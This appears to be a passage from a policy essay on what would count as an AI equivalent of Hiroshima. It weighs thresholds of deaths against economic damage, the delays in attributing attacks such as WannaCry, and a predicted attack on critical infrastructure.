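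An AI counterpart to Hiroshima would have to be an event with a known date that killed many people or did comparable damage, above a threshold set in advance. The evidence of AI's role would also have to be strong enough to persuade governments with opposing interests, above all those of the United States and China. Mythos Preview and the Hugging Face break-in have dates and a clear link to AI, but neither caused harm on that scale. The slower harms Grossman describes may be large, but they have no date.

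The evidence may arrive well after the event. The US government publicly blamed North Korea for WannaCry in December 2017, seven months after the attack. In such a case, the count should still start from the attack. If it started when blame was assigned, a slow investigation would make the governments conducting it appear to have responded quickly.

An event that is hard to classify may happen soon. Garton Ash quotes Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, as expecting a "very significant event" affecting critical infrastructure within four to six months, or by late February 2027. An attack that cut off a region's electricity for a week might kill few people but cost billions of dollars. It would count as an event like Hiroshima under a test based on economic damage but not under one based on deaths, so the observer has to choose a test before it happens.
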